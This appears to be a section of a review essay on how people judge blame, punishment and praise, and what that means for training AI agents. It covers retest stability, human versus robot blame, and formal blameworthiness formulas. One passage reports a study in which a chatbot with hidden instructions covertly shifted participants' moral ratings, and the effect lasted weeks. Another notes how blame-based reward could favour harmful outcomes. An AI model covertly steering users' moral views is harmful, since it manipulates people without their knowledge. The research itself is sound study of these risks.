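*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier, smaller version of this study, with up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of its two experiments, 52 people gave their more frequent answer at least 99% of the time when nearly everyone favoured the same patient, and 86% to 88% of the time when opinion was divided. In one case, 53% of all answers favoured one patient and 47% the other, yet individuals gave their more frequent answer 86% of the time. That figure would have been about 60% if everyone had been guessing, so the near-even split came mostly from lasting disagreement between people.

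Deciding who should get a kidney differs from deciding who deserves reward or punishment. Past violent crime was the feature most closely related to what a patient deserves, since some participants may have thought that a patient with a violent past deserved the kidney less. Others may have worried about what that patient would do with more years of life. The stability figures cover all the features together, so they don't measure how consistently participants judged violent crime in particular.

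### Sentencing the same offender twice

The most direct evidence on punishment is from an old, very small study. In *Sentencing Disparity*, McFatter (1986) had nine American judges sentence the same offenders for the same crimes on two occasions. Sentences can vary because some judges are harsher overall, because judges view particular crimes differently, or because one judge treats the same case differently on another day. For most of the 13 crimes, inconsistency between occasions contributed more to the disparity than principled disagreement between judges.

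This differs from the kidney results, perhaps because judges set an amount rather than choosing between two patients. A small shift in a judge's view can add months to a sentence, while a small shift in someone's view of two patients can leave their choice unchanged. The finding also does not fully fit the idea that amounts vary because each person has their own unit of punishment, since a judge with a fixed unit would be equally harsh or lenient every time.

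Uhl, a PhD student whose work is described in an article from the University of Cambridge, doubts that busy judges pay much attention to hypothetical cases, so studies like McFatter's may be measuring inattention rather than real inconsistency. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions from them about actual courts. It is still a problem for anyone who trains a model on questionnaires, because inattentive answers would go into the training data too.

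A group's average judgement can stay the same even when individuals change theirs. *When resources run short* reports an experiment in which participants could punish someone for treating a third person unfairly. They punished less under economic scarcity, and did so again two months later. The average effect would be the same if the people who punished most the first time punished least the second, as long as others took their place.

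### Five minutes with a chatbot

People may also change their judgements because someone has argued with them. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this with 53 people in Hong Kong, 47 of whom returned after two weeks. Participants read descriptions of eight fairly minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They rated from 1 to 9 how immoral each wrong was and how much punishment the wrongdoer deserved.

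After each case, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. In the other four, it discussed the case, with hidden instructions to make participants more lenient if their immorality rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below. The table shows average ratings for the 26 people who had at least one conversation of each kind and returned for the follow-up.

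| Rating | Chatbot's aim | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immorality | Stricter | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Immorality | More lenient | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Immorality | None (neutral topic) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Punishment | Stricter | 3.23 | 3.94 | 4.25 |
| Punishment | More lenient | 6.52 | 6.35 | 6.23 |
| Punishment | None (neutral topic) | 4.46 | 4.49 | 4.40 |

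Immorality ratings shifted in the direction the chatbot argued for, and the shift was still present two weeks later. Participants found the persuading chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so they probably did not realise that it was influencing them.

The effect on punishment was weaker. Across all the cases the chatbot argued about, punishment ratings moved toward its position by about 13% of their starting value, compared with a 3% change in the neutral cases. After two weeks the figures were 7% and 4%, no longer a clear difference. But where the chatbot argued for strictness, punishment ratings had risen by about a point at the follow-up, although the smaller rise just after the conversation was not statistically significant. Teng and colleagues point out that they had instructed the chatbot to change views about immorality, not punishment.

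The evidence that the chatbot changed immorality ratings immediately is better than the evidence that the change lasted. The chatbot mostly argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing cases with similar starting ratings. Just after the conversation, ratings had clearly moved only in the cases the chatbot had argued about. But over the next two weeks, high ratings in the neutral cases fell too, so some of the lasting leniency might have appeared without any persuasion.

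### A change of mind or noise?

A person may change their answer because they have reconsidered the question, or because they were tired or distracted on one of the occasions. An agent meant to follow that person's moral views should take account of the first kind of change and ignore the second.

To test whether people had changed their ratings for good reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong questioned 241 of their respondents a third time. A change made for good reasons should usually last, but the odds of a change were about three times as high for ratings that had already changed once. Only 16% of respondents said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and they made only about 17% of the changes. Scores for open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would switch sides. Most of the changes therefore look like noise, although people do not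 always know why they have changed their minds.

A change of judgement can last without being well considered. Participants' ratings would look the same whether the chatbot had given them good reasons, such as harm they had overlooked, or had just kept their attention on whatever suited its instructions.

People's judgements sometimes shift in a consistent direction even when they have heard no new argument. *The dynamics of behavior in modified dictator games* describes an experiment with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Players who could reconsider after filling in a questionnaire rejected fewer offers than players who had no second chance. One explanation is that people punish in anger and then cool down. If so, an agent trained on people's initial decisions would be more punitive than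 one trained on their reconsidered decisions.

A single survey cannot distinguish these possibilities because it contains only one answer to each case. Asking twice shows whether an answer has changed, but not whether it will change back. Even with many repetitions, the order of the answers matters. Suppose Maria sees a case six times and answers A, A, A, B, B, B, while Tom answers A, B, A, B, A, B. Both have a response stability of 0.5. Maria has probably changed her mind, so an agent acting for her should choose B. Tom seems to have no settled view, and his latest answer is a poor guide to his next one.

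Orderly changes can be ambiguous too. Keswani and colleagues' participants who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have got tired and taken shortcuts. A model should give more weight to their later answers if they had worked out what mattered, but to their earlier answers if they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone are not enough and researchers should also ask people for their reasons.

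### The limit on prediction

Noise limits how accurately any model can predict a person. Suppose someone judges 60 easy cases and 40 hard ones, giving their usual answer 99% of the time in the easy cases and 85% of the time in the hard ones. A model does best by always predicting the usual answer, which will be right in 0.99 × 60 + 0.85 × 40 = 93.4 of the 100 cases on average. If the remaining variation is random, neither more data nor a larger model will remove the other 6.6 errors.

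A model that has learned someone's usual answers can predict their answers better than a questionnaire they filled in a week ago. In a hard case, the person gives their usual answer with a probability of 0.85, so two answers match with a probability of 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. In an easy case, two answers match with a probability of 0.98. Last week's answers would therefore correctly predict about 89 of this week's 100.

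Ratings on a scale have a similar limit. If the noise on each occasion is independent and equally large, the highest correlation a model can achieve with one day's ratings is the square root of the correlation between the two days. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reported a correlation of 0.66 between days, which gives a limit of 0.81. If a model predicted how different people would rate one of their dilemmas with a correlation of 0.75, it would already be close to that limit.

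This limit probably explains at least part of the higher error rates for Keswani and colleagues' unstable participants. Those participants also considered more features, which makes a person's choices harder to learn from a small sample.

The limit is still unknown for judgements of reward and punishment. McFatter's nine judges are too few to establish it for punishment, and there seem to be no retests of judgements about reward. A team training a model on such judgements could estimate the limit by repeating some cases in its own survey. Without that estimate, the team could not tell whether a model that is right 85% of the time could still improve substantially or has already learned nearly everything it can.

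## Do people judge machines as they judge people?

The respondents in these studies judged people, and occasionally companies. An AI agent trained on their answers would learn how people judge a careless mother or a drunk driver, but people might judge a machine differently for doing the same thing. To test this, researchers give separate groups of respondents the same vignette with either a person or a machine as the actor.

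### The runaway mine train

The psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind in 2015, using two online experiments with 316 people in total. They set the trolley dilemma in a coal mine. Four miners are on a train that has lost its brakes and steering and will crash into a wall. Either a repairman or an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot", depending on the version, can switch the train to a side rail, where it will kill one miner.

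Respondents blamed the repairman more for switching the train than for doing nothing. Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that respondents blamed the robot more for doing nothing. A later article, *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, more cautiously reports that robots received almost as much blame for doing nothing as for switching. On either description, doing nothing did not reduce blame for the robot as much as it did for the repairman.

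Readers could picture an "advanced robot" in many ways, so Malle and Scheutz added drawings of a human, a humanoid robot, a mechanical-looking robot and an AI with no body. The reversed pattern of blame appeared for the mechanical-looking robot but not for the humanoid one. The difference between human and robot could also disappear with a change of wording, if the text described directing the train "toward the single miner", which draws attention to the victim, instead of switching it onto the side rail.

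In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave the mine scenario to 1,002 American adults to test whether thinking about the humans who programmed the robot changes people's moral judgements. One group judged the repairman and another judged the robot. A third group judged the same robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it, and a fourth judged the engineers for programming it. Everyone answered two questions about switching the train.

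| Who respondents judged | Switching is permissible | The train should be switched |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who program the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Respondents held the repairman and the robot to much the same standard, as the 5.6-point gap in the last column could easily be due to chance. Approval fell when the text mentioned the engineers, although any reader could have inferred that someone had programmed the robot.

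The differences among the four groups are statistically significant overall, but some of the comparisons between individual groups are uncertain. With roughly 250 people in each group, a gap of nine percentage points has a margin of error of about eight. The most reliable result is that fewer people thought the engineers should program the robot to switch the train than thought the robot should switch it when the text did not mention the engineers.

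Chen and Xie suggest two explanations. People may accept sacrificing one person for four as a tragic exception but dislike programming a robot to do it as a rule. Or they may object to giving a machine such a decision. When respondents explained their answers, 12.4% of those who judged the programmed robot objected mainly that robots are not moral agents, compared with 7.6% of those who judged the robot without its programmers. The vignette also did not specify whether the engineers had written an explicit rule or trained the robot on data, and people might judge a written rule more strictly.

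The similar answers about the repairman and the robot don't necessarily contradict the early findings on blame, because what an actor should do is a different question from how much blame the actor deserves afterwards. Chen and Xie cite thirteen later studies by Malle and colleagues in which people held humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like this one, but blamed humans less than robots for doing nothing. Chen and Xie also describe the choice as directing the train towards the single miner, which is similar to the wording that can remove the difference in blame.

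### Other dilemmas, other differences

People sometimes blame a human more for doing nothing than for acting. In another story, a military drone can launch a strike that would prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child, or cancel the strike and risk the attack. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* recounts that respondents blamed a human pilot far more for cancelling than for launching, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either decision.

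Malle, Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, attribute the difference to the actor's place in society. People less readily see an artificial agent as part of a social structure, so they explain and justify its actions differently. A pilot who cancels a strike presumably lets down commanders who expected him to carry it out. Respondents may not have thought the machine owed anyone obedience, even though an army would surely expect it to obey.

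People want machines to consider more than the number of lives saved. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 people, on a rescue in which the rescuer could not avoid choosing by doing nothing. Respondents judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident. They apparently expected the robot to consider what the victims deserved. Chen and Xie cite research by Kneer and Viehoff which found that, when resources are scarce, people are more likely to want an AI than a human to put fairness above the greatest total benefit.

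Some findings conflict for reasons that remain unexplained. In one study of car crashes, people held a self-driving car less responsible than a human driver for an equally severe accident. In another, they judged the crash more harshly when automation caused it, and put more blame on the automation and its designers. The option of blaming designers may have contributed to the difference, but the two studies probably differed in other ways too. Komatsu and colleagues found no difference in how people judged humans and robots, even in judgements of wrongness, where Malle and colleagues had found one.

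### Equally wrong, but less to blame

Companies are a useful comparison because people are used to blaming them even though they have no minds in the ordinary sense. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) gave each of 513 Americans one of 12 versions of a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Jarvis is an employee, a subcontracting company or a robot that makes its own decisions, and either knows about the pollution or doesn't. In a dry season many people fall ill, while in a rainy season the fertiliser washes away and nobody does.

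Blame depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot. Participants blamed the company about as much as the employee. They judged the robot's action roughly as wrong as the same action by the other two, but they blamed the robot less when people fell ill.

The robot that knew about the pollution even received less blame when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm, although a bad outcome usually increases blame. The evidence for this is weak, because each version had only about 43 readers and the difference barely reached statistical significance. Stuart and Kneer suspect that serious harm makes people look for a human who is really responsible, and that they have less reason to look beyond the robot when nothing has happened.

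Another possibility is that people don't believe a robot can really know anything. To test this, Stuart and Kneer let respondents choose weaker descriptions, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Respondents chose these no more often for the robot than for the employee or the company.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany about a wartime pilot who bombs soldiers trying to surrender. Here too, participants rated the bombing about equally wrong whether the pilot was a human or an autonomous AI system.

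### Can people want to punish a machine?

If an AI pilot commits a war crime, it is hard to say whom to punish. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that punishment requires an offender who can suffer, which rules out the machine. Its programmers and commanding officer may have taken every reasonable precaution and been unable to predict what it would do. But people still want someone to be punished for the deaths. The philosopher John Danaher calls this mismatch a "retribution gap", and Lima and colleagues write of a "punishment gap".

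Kneer and Christen describe two unfair ways people might fill the gap. They might punish engineers who did nothing wrong, or blame the machine and let careless engineers off. A manufacturer would have an interest in encouraging the second mistake.

*People May Punish, Not Blame, Robots* (Lee, Ruijten and colleagues, 2021) reports two online studies in which 108 Americans and 106 Dutch people watched videos of Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao recounted the mine dilemma and admitted that it had let the four miners die. In some videos it looked down and spoke of guilt and shame, and in others it gave only the facts. Respondents rated how much blame and punishment the robot deserved for the deaths, from 1 (none) to 7 (the maximum).

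| Average rating | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| American respondents | 3.13 | 2.64 |
| Dutch respondents | 2.59 | 2.18 |

These averages hardly fit the title, since respondents assigned slightly less punishment than blame. The title is based on statistical models that predicted each respondent's ratings from how much thinking and feeling that person saw in the robot. The models for punishment were statistically significant, and the main models for blame were not. These results concern what predicts the ratings, not how high they are. They also don't show that blame and punishment really differ, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

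When another 106 people met the robot in a laboratory, neither model was statistically significant. All three studies also lacked a human actor for comparison, so they can't show whether people are more or less willing to punish a robot than a person. They do suggest that most people see little point in punishing a robot.

### Acting on a machine's advice

Machines often advise people instead of acting, which leaves a human to punish. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra studied this with real money in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025). A first group chose either to keep 100 points or to keep 60 and give 40 to a climate charity. Before choosing, some read advice recommending either the selfish option or the generous one, written by another person or by the language model GPT-4.

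A representative sample of 633 Americans then judged these choices. For each choice, they could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who made it, and that person would lose three points for every point spent. The judges knew what the advice had recommended and whether it came from a human or an AI, but did not read the advice itself. The table shows the average number of points they spent to punish a selfish choice.

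| Advice before the selfish choice | From a human | From an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Be generous | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Judges spent 5.41 on average to punish selfish people who had received no advice, so those people lost a little over 16 points. Judges therefore treated bad advice as a partial excuse, and they punished selfish people more for ignoring good advice. Who had given the advice made no detectable difference.

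When someone followed selfish advice, judges did hold a human adviser slightly more responsible than an AI adviser. On a scale from 0 (all responsibility with the person who chose) to 100 (all with the adviser), the human adviser averaged 37.8 and the AI adviser 35.7. Leib and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. The judges could not punish the adviser, so the experiment does not show whether they would have punished a human more than an AI for bad advice.

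### Credit for good deeds

The same scale provides a little evidence about credit. When someone followed advice to be generous, people again assigned slightly more of the responsibility to a human adviser (37.5) than to an AI adviser (35.0), as they did for bad advice. People may therefore give an AI slightly less credit for good advice. But they could hold an adviser responsible for a good choice without thinking the adviser deserved praise, let alone a reward.

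The favourable ratings for the robot that rescued an innocent person are also only indirect evidence about praise, because approving of a decision is different from giving the robot credit for it. A better test would use the fertiliser vignette with a good side effect, such as cleaner groundwater, and ask how much praise the employee, the company and the robot each deserve. Knobe's chairman got little credit for a benefit he didn't care about, and people might treat a robot the same way if they doubt that it cares about anything.

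### Blaming AIs for one another

People sometimes hold a criminal's biological relatives responsible for the crime. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) tested whether blame also spreads from one AI to others. In the study's vignette, an assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, and its colleagues get into trouble for poor performance. In a neutral version, the assistant installs ordinary software and does its job.

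In their second experiment, 684 Americans read about an assistant called Ezal, who was either a human or an AI. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely AIs and humans in general were to behave immorally. The table shows the ratings for whichever group Ezal belonged to, humans or AIs.

| Group | After the neutral story | After the wrongdoing |
|---|---|---|
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 |

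Reading about one AI's wrongdoing lowered people's opinion of AIs, while reading about one human's wrongdoing barely changed their opinion of humans. After reading about the AI, respondents also thought AIs in general deserved less moral concern. The "double standard" in the title refers to this change. Even after reading about the wrongdoing, people rated AIs as less likely than humans to behave immorally, and they judged the human Ezal more harshly than the AI Ezal.

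An earlier experiment with 720 people used the narrower groups of chatbot assistants and human personal assistants. One assistant's wrongdoing lowered opinions of its group whether it was a chatbot or a human, with no significant difference between the two. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans, and that humans are also the respondents' own group. Respondents have also met so many humans that a single story can hardly change their view of humanity.

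Some of this generalising is reasonable. If two assistants run copies of the same model, misconduct by one is good evidence about how the other will behave. It is weaker evidence about an AI from a different company. But on the ordinary view of desert, neither the copy nor the other company's AI deserves blame for something it did not do. An agent that learned to assess other AIs from people's reactions could learn to penalise them for resembling an offender.

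### Which standard should a machine learn?

Chen and Xie distinguish three standards that designers could use: what people expect of a human in the situation, what they expect of a machine, and what they expect of the people who build the machine. Surveys about human actors provide only the first, which is the relevant standard for an agent that judges humans, such as one that recommends bonuses for employees. It may be the wrong one if the agent also uses these judgements to choose its own actions or assess other machines.

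Suppose a repair robot is trained on people's judgements of human repairmen and chooses whichever action it predicts people will blame least. In the mine, it would leave the train alone, because people blame a man less for doing nothing than for switching the train. If the early results hold, people would blame the robot for doing nothing at least about as much as for switching the train, and possibly more. Correct predictions of how people judge a man could therefore still mislead the robot about how they would judge it.

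Asking people to judge machines directly solves this problem but can create another. Stuart and Kneer worry about systems that learn from blame. For example, a robot might lose one point of reward for each point of blame. If people gave it 5 points for taking a risk that harmed no one and 4 for taking the same risk and making people ill, training would favour the outcome in which people fell ill. A designer might therefore ask people to judge the risk before they learn the outcome.

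The answers may also depend on how much the survey mentions the machine's makers. Chen and Xie warn that people might accept a system's behaviour until they learn that somebody deliberately programmed it. Most users of a commercial AI agent know that a company built it, so a survey that leaves the company out could overstate how much they would accept.

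## Can judgements of desert be written as a formula?

A machine that assigns blame, or tries to avoid it, needs a way to work out how much blame an act deserves. One approach is to describe each case with a few variables, such as what else the actor could have done and how likely each option was to cause harm, and calculate blame from them. Psychological theories are rarely exact enough for this. The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which researchers have also proposed as a design for machines, divides a judgement into components but lacks the exact rules a programmer would need to score and combine them.

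### A causal model of a broken bottle

Most attempts at such rules start from a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations showing how some depend on others. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner give a small example. Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. Billy is waiting with his own rock and would have thrown it if she hadn't. The model needs three variables, each equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no:

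- S: whether Suzy throws
- B: whether Billy throws, with B = 1 − S
- whether the bottle breaks, which is 1 if S or B is 1

We work out what would have happened otherwise by setting a variable to a different value and recalculating. If Suzy does not throw (S = 0), Billy does (B = 1), and the bottle still breaks. Under the simplest test of causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it, so Suzy did not break the bottle. Halpern and Judea Pearl solved this problem by letting other variables keep their actual values. Billy did not actually throw, so we hold B at 0. The bottle then survives if S is 0, so Suzy counts as a cause.

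*Responsibility and blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) treats responsibility as a matter of degree. A person's responsibility is 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the person's act decisive. In a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a responsibility of 1. In an 11–0 vote, five others would have to switch before a voter's own vote became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. This measure ignores what the person would have had to give up to act differently.

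### The degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added cost. Their formula compares what the actor did, a, with an alternative, b. It starts with how much more likely the harm was under a:

δ = probability of harm after a − probability of harm after b

If the result is negative, δ is 0. The formula then reduces δ if the alternative would have cost the actor more:

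degree of blameworthiness = δ × (N − extra cost of b) / N

The extra cost is 0 if b costs no more than a. N controls how much the cost matters, and must be larger than the cost of any option. If the actor had several alternatives, the degree of blameworthiness is the highest score from these comparisons.

Suppose a landlord knows that a boiler is faulty. If he does nothing, there is a 0.8 chance that it will poison his tenant. A repair would cut the chance to 0.1 but cost him 20 units more than doing nothing. If he does nothing, δ is 0.7, and his blameworthiness depends on N.

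| N | Factor for cost | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.69 |

The landlord, the boiler and the price of the repair are the same in every row. Someone who thinks that money is hardly an excuse for endangering a tenant will choose a larger N than someone more sympathetic to the landlord. The causal model doesn't determine N, so choosing it is itself a moral judgement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call the size of the reduction "somewhat subjective" and expect N to vary between situations. They included cost because of cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. With a suitably low N, Bob gets almost no blame.

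The lower limit on N has the odd effect that merely adding an expensive option raises the landlord's minimum blameworthiness, even if nobody would have expected him to take it. Suppose he could also have moved his tenant to a hotel, which would have removed the risk but cost 60 units. N must now be more than 60, so his blameworthiness for doing nothing is at least about 0.47, whereas before it could have been close to zero.

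The designer also has to decide whose probabilities to use. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge a drunk driver who thought he was unlikely to hit anyone, or a doctor who never read the warnings about a drug, by what they should have believed. But Brown sprinkled harmless poppy seeds on his rival's salad, believing they would kill his rival. Accurate probabilities would make his blameworthiness 0, yet most of Cushman's respondents wanted to send him to prison. One solution would be to use either the actor's beliefs or a reasonable person's, whichever implies the greater risk.

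The probabilities describe the situation before the act, so the outcome doesn't affect the score. Hal and Peter, who drove home equally drunk, get the same score although only Peter killed someone. This matches how most people judge blame when they compare two such cases, but many still want to punish the unlucky actor more.

Some of the formula's other results are harder to accept. In a philosophical example, Jones poisons Smith. If he hadn't, a man called Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, δ and Jones's blameworthiness are both 0, even though Jones meant to kill Smith. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable, partly because nobody could really be certain of Black's success. But a jury would probably blame Jones just as much even if Black's success were certain.

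Groups cause a similar difficulty. If every fisherman in a village rightly expects the others to overfish, the formula assigns each of them very little blame, because one boat makes little difference. Together they destroy the stock, and if the formula treats them as a single actor, their blameworthiness is close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave open how to divide the group's blame among its members.

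### Do such formulas match people's answers?

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner tried their formula on examples from philosophy, not on survey answers, but psychologists have tested related models of responsibility. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on explanation, describes a game in which groups of players counted triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better at predicting how responsible people held each player than the simple test of whether that player's answer had changed the result. It also did better than a measure of how far off each player's count was.

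Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, including Halpern, tested the measure on votes by five-member committees in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (2021). Forty people rated how important one member's vote was in each of 27 cases. They rated a vote as more important the closer it came to being decisive. But they rated the only vote in favour, when one was enough, about 22 points higher on a 100-point scale than one of five votes in favour when all five were needed. Both votes were decisive, so the measure gives each a responsibility of 1. To account for the difference, Langenhoff and colleagues added the number of people who contributed to the outcome.

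They also asked how surprising each vote was, for example because a member had voted against their party. Surprise and importance together predicted how responsible other people held the voters. When the policies raised moral issues, importance mattered more for judgements of responsibility, and surprise for judgements of wrongness. A formula fitted to one kind of judgement could therefore predict the other poorly.

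The degree of blameworthiness does not include intention, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define separately. Roughly, people intend an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to it. They did not combine the two because it was unclear how to do so. Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg, in *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, tried a weighted sum. Participants watched animations in which a red figure tries to reach a star in time while a blue figure moves boxes to help or hinder it. Some participants judged what the blue figure intended, others whether the red figure would have succeeded without the blue figure's involvement, and 50 more rated how responsible the blue figure was for the result. In the second experiment, the blue figure could also mislead the red one, for instance by seeming to help at first. The table shows how closely the predictions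 of three models correlated with the average responsibility ratings.

| Model | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference made | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference made only | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The combined model fitted best in both experiments, but the weight of intention fell from 0.69 in the first to 0.38 in the second, while the weight of making a difference rose from 0.25 to 0.55. According to these models, a figure that clearly intended the result but made no difference to it would score about 72 out of 100 in the first experiment and 43 in the second. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula would give it 0. People seem to combine the two factors in a way closer to addition, but a designer could not copy the weights from one setting to another.

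The averages also hide differences between people. The combined model was the best predictor for 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but for only 14 of 50 in the second. For the rest, a model with only one of the factors usually did better. Wu and colleagues suggest that the more complicated scenes left people unsure, so they relied on different cues. The models' inputs were other participants' ratings of intention and of the difference made, so people had already interpreted the scene. A computer simulation reproduced those ratings well, with correlations between 0.88 and 0.97, but it had a complete description of a very simple world.

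Further experiments have added more factors. *Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) found that a group member's blame depends on the number of ways they could have become decisive. *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) added how essential the person seemed before anyone acted. According to *If not me, then who?* (Wu and Gerstenberg), it also matters how easily someone else could have taken the person's place.

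Most of these studies asked about responsibility rather than blame. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that mitigating facts can reduce blame while responsibility remains. A driver who swerves to avoid a child and hits a parked car is responsible for the damage, but few people would blame him much. A good fit to ratings of responsibility is therefore only indirect evidence that a formula can predict blame, and even weaker evidence that it can predict punishment.

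### When is it acceptable to cut in line?

A formula can also start from a rule and specify its exceptions. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, did this for the rule against cutting in line. They recruited 407 people online and analysed answers from the 301 who passed an attention check. The study used 25 cases, set in a deli, at an airport security check or outside a bathroom. Nearly nine in ten people accepted a diabetic who urgently needed sugar cutting the line at the deli. About six in ten accepted it from a passenger whose flight left in 20 minutes, and about two in ten from someone who just wanted to order a sandwich.

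Respondents also estimated how much better or worse off the cutting would make the person doing it, the first, middle and last people in line, and everyone in line combined. They were also asked what would happen if everyone in that situation cut in line, and these answers were the most strongly related to whether they found the cutting acceptable. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (*When rules are over-ruled*, 2024) propose the related idea that people sometimes decide whether breaking a rule is permissible by imagining what everyone affected would agree to if they could bargain.

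Awad and colleagues built a three-layer model called a SEP-net. The first layer describes the scene, the second contains estimates of its effects, and the third gives the judgement. The simpler of two versions sorts people's answers to each question about a case into four groups, from low to high, and records whether most people in each group accepted the cutting. To predict a new person's judgement, it finds that person's group for each of six questions and takes the majority judgement across those six groups. The usual answer for the location breaks any ties.

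This version predicted 78.7% of judgements correctly. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored the same, although the paper describes its own approach as more accurate. The SEP-net's advantage is that a reader can follow how it reaches a prediction.

Going by the answers listed in the paper's appendix, always predicting the most common answer to each case would be right about 72% of the time. The model reached 78.7%, only a few percentage points higher, and it used each person's own estimates, which an agent watching a real line would not have. Awad and colleagues asked for each judgement only once, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from people's inconsistency. They also asked what was acceptable, not how much blame someone deserved for cutting in line without a good reason.

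### Learning the numbers from data

A designer could estimate the probabilities and costs from records of what people do, instead of choosing them by hand. Hammond and Belle (2018), in *Deep Tractable Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, wrote a program that does this for Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula. It estimates how much people value each outcome on the assumption that the better an option's expected result, the more often people choose it. But in data from more than 1,000 players of a management game, there was no obvious link between how often players used a strategy and how happy they were with the results.

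Hammond and Belle still had to set N themselves. One of their examples uses a small survey about a runaway train, in which a switch that would save five people works only 60% of the time. Someone who pulls the switch gets a blameworthiness score of 0.307 for the five deaths, because jumping in front of the train would certainly have saved them. N was only 10% above the lowest value the formula allowed, so the cost of dying could hardly have reduced the score any further. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had included cost in the formula so that people would not be blamed for refusing to sacrifice their lives.

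The program's scores were zero in the cases where Hammond and Belle expected no blame, and higher where they expected more. They acknowledge that checking whether the scores are correct would be very difficult, at least without an extensive survey of people's opinions.

### From a real scene to a deserved amount

Applying a formula requires choosing which variables describe the case, and this choice can change the verdict. In a variant of the trolley dilemma, the side track loops back to the main one, so the trolley stops only because it hits the man on the loop. If the causal model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the person at the switch intended to hit the man but not to kill him. If one variable represents both the collision and the death, the definition implies that the person intended to kill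 him.

Everyday cases have the same problem. Awad and colleagues had to decide whether each person in line wanted the "main service", and they admit that someone could define a deli's main service as getting anything from the cashier. Causal models also fit some situations poorly. The models described here do not allow two variables to influence each other, and *Causality in the human niche* (2025) lists two-way influences among the things such models handle awkwardly. A quarrel in which each person provokes the other is one example.

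A degree of blameworthiness is also not enough to set a punishment, because it does not depend on how bad the harm is. Suppose one act raises the chance of a broken window by 0.7, another raises the chance of a death by 0.7, and both actors could have avoided the risk without giving anything up. Both get a score of 0.7. The formula therefore cannot reproduce even the ranking of crimes, on which people agree closely. A designer could multiply the score by a rating of the harm's severity, but would still have to convert the result into years or dollars, and that is where people disagree most.

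Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also sketch a formula for praise, which differs from a simple reversal of the one for blame. It compares the act with a default, usually doing nothing or whatever people would expect. Without this default, Bob would deserve full credit for Tom's survival on any day he did not shoot Tom. Unintended benefits earn no praise, so Knobe's second chairman would get none for helping the environment. Good deeds that require more sacrifice earn more praise, but only for as much sacrifice as the least demanding equally effective act would have required.

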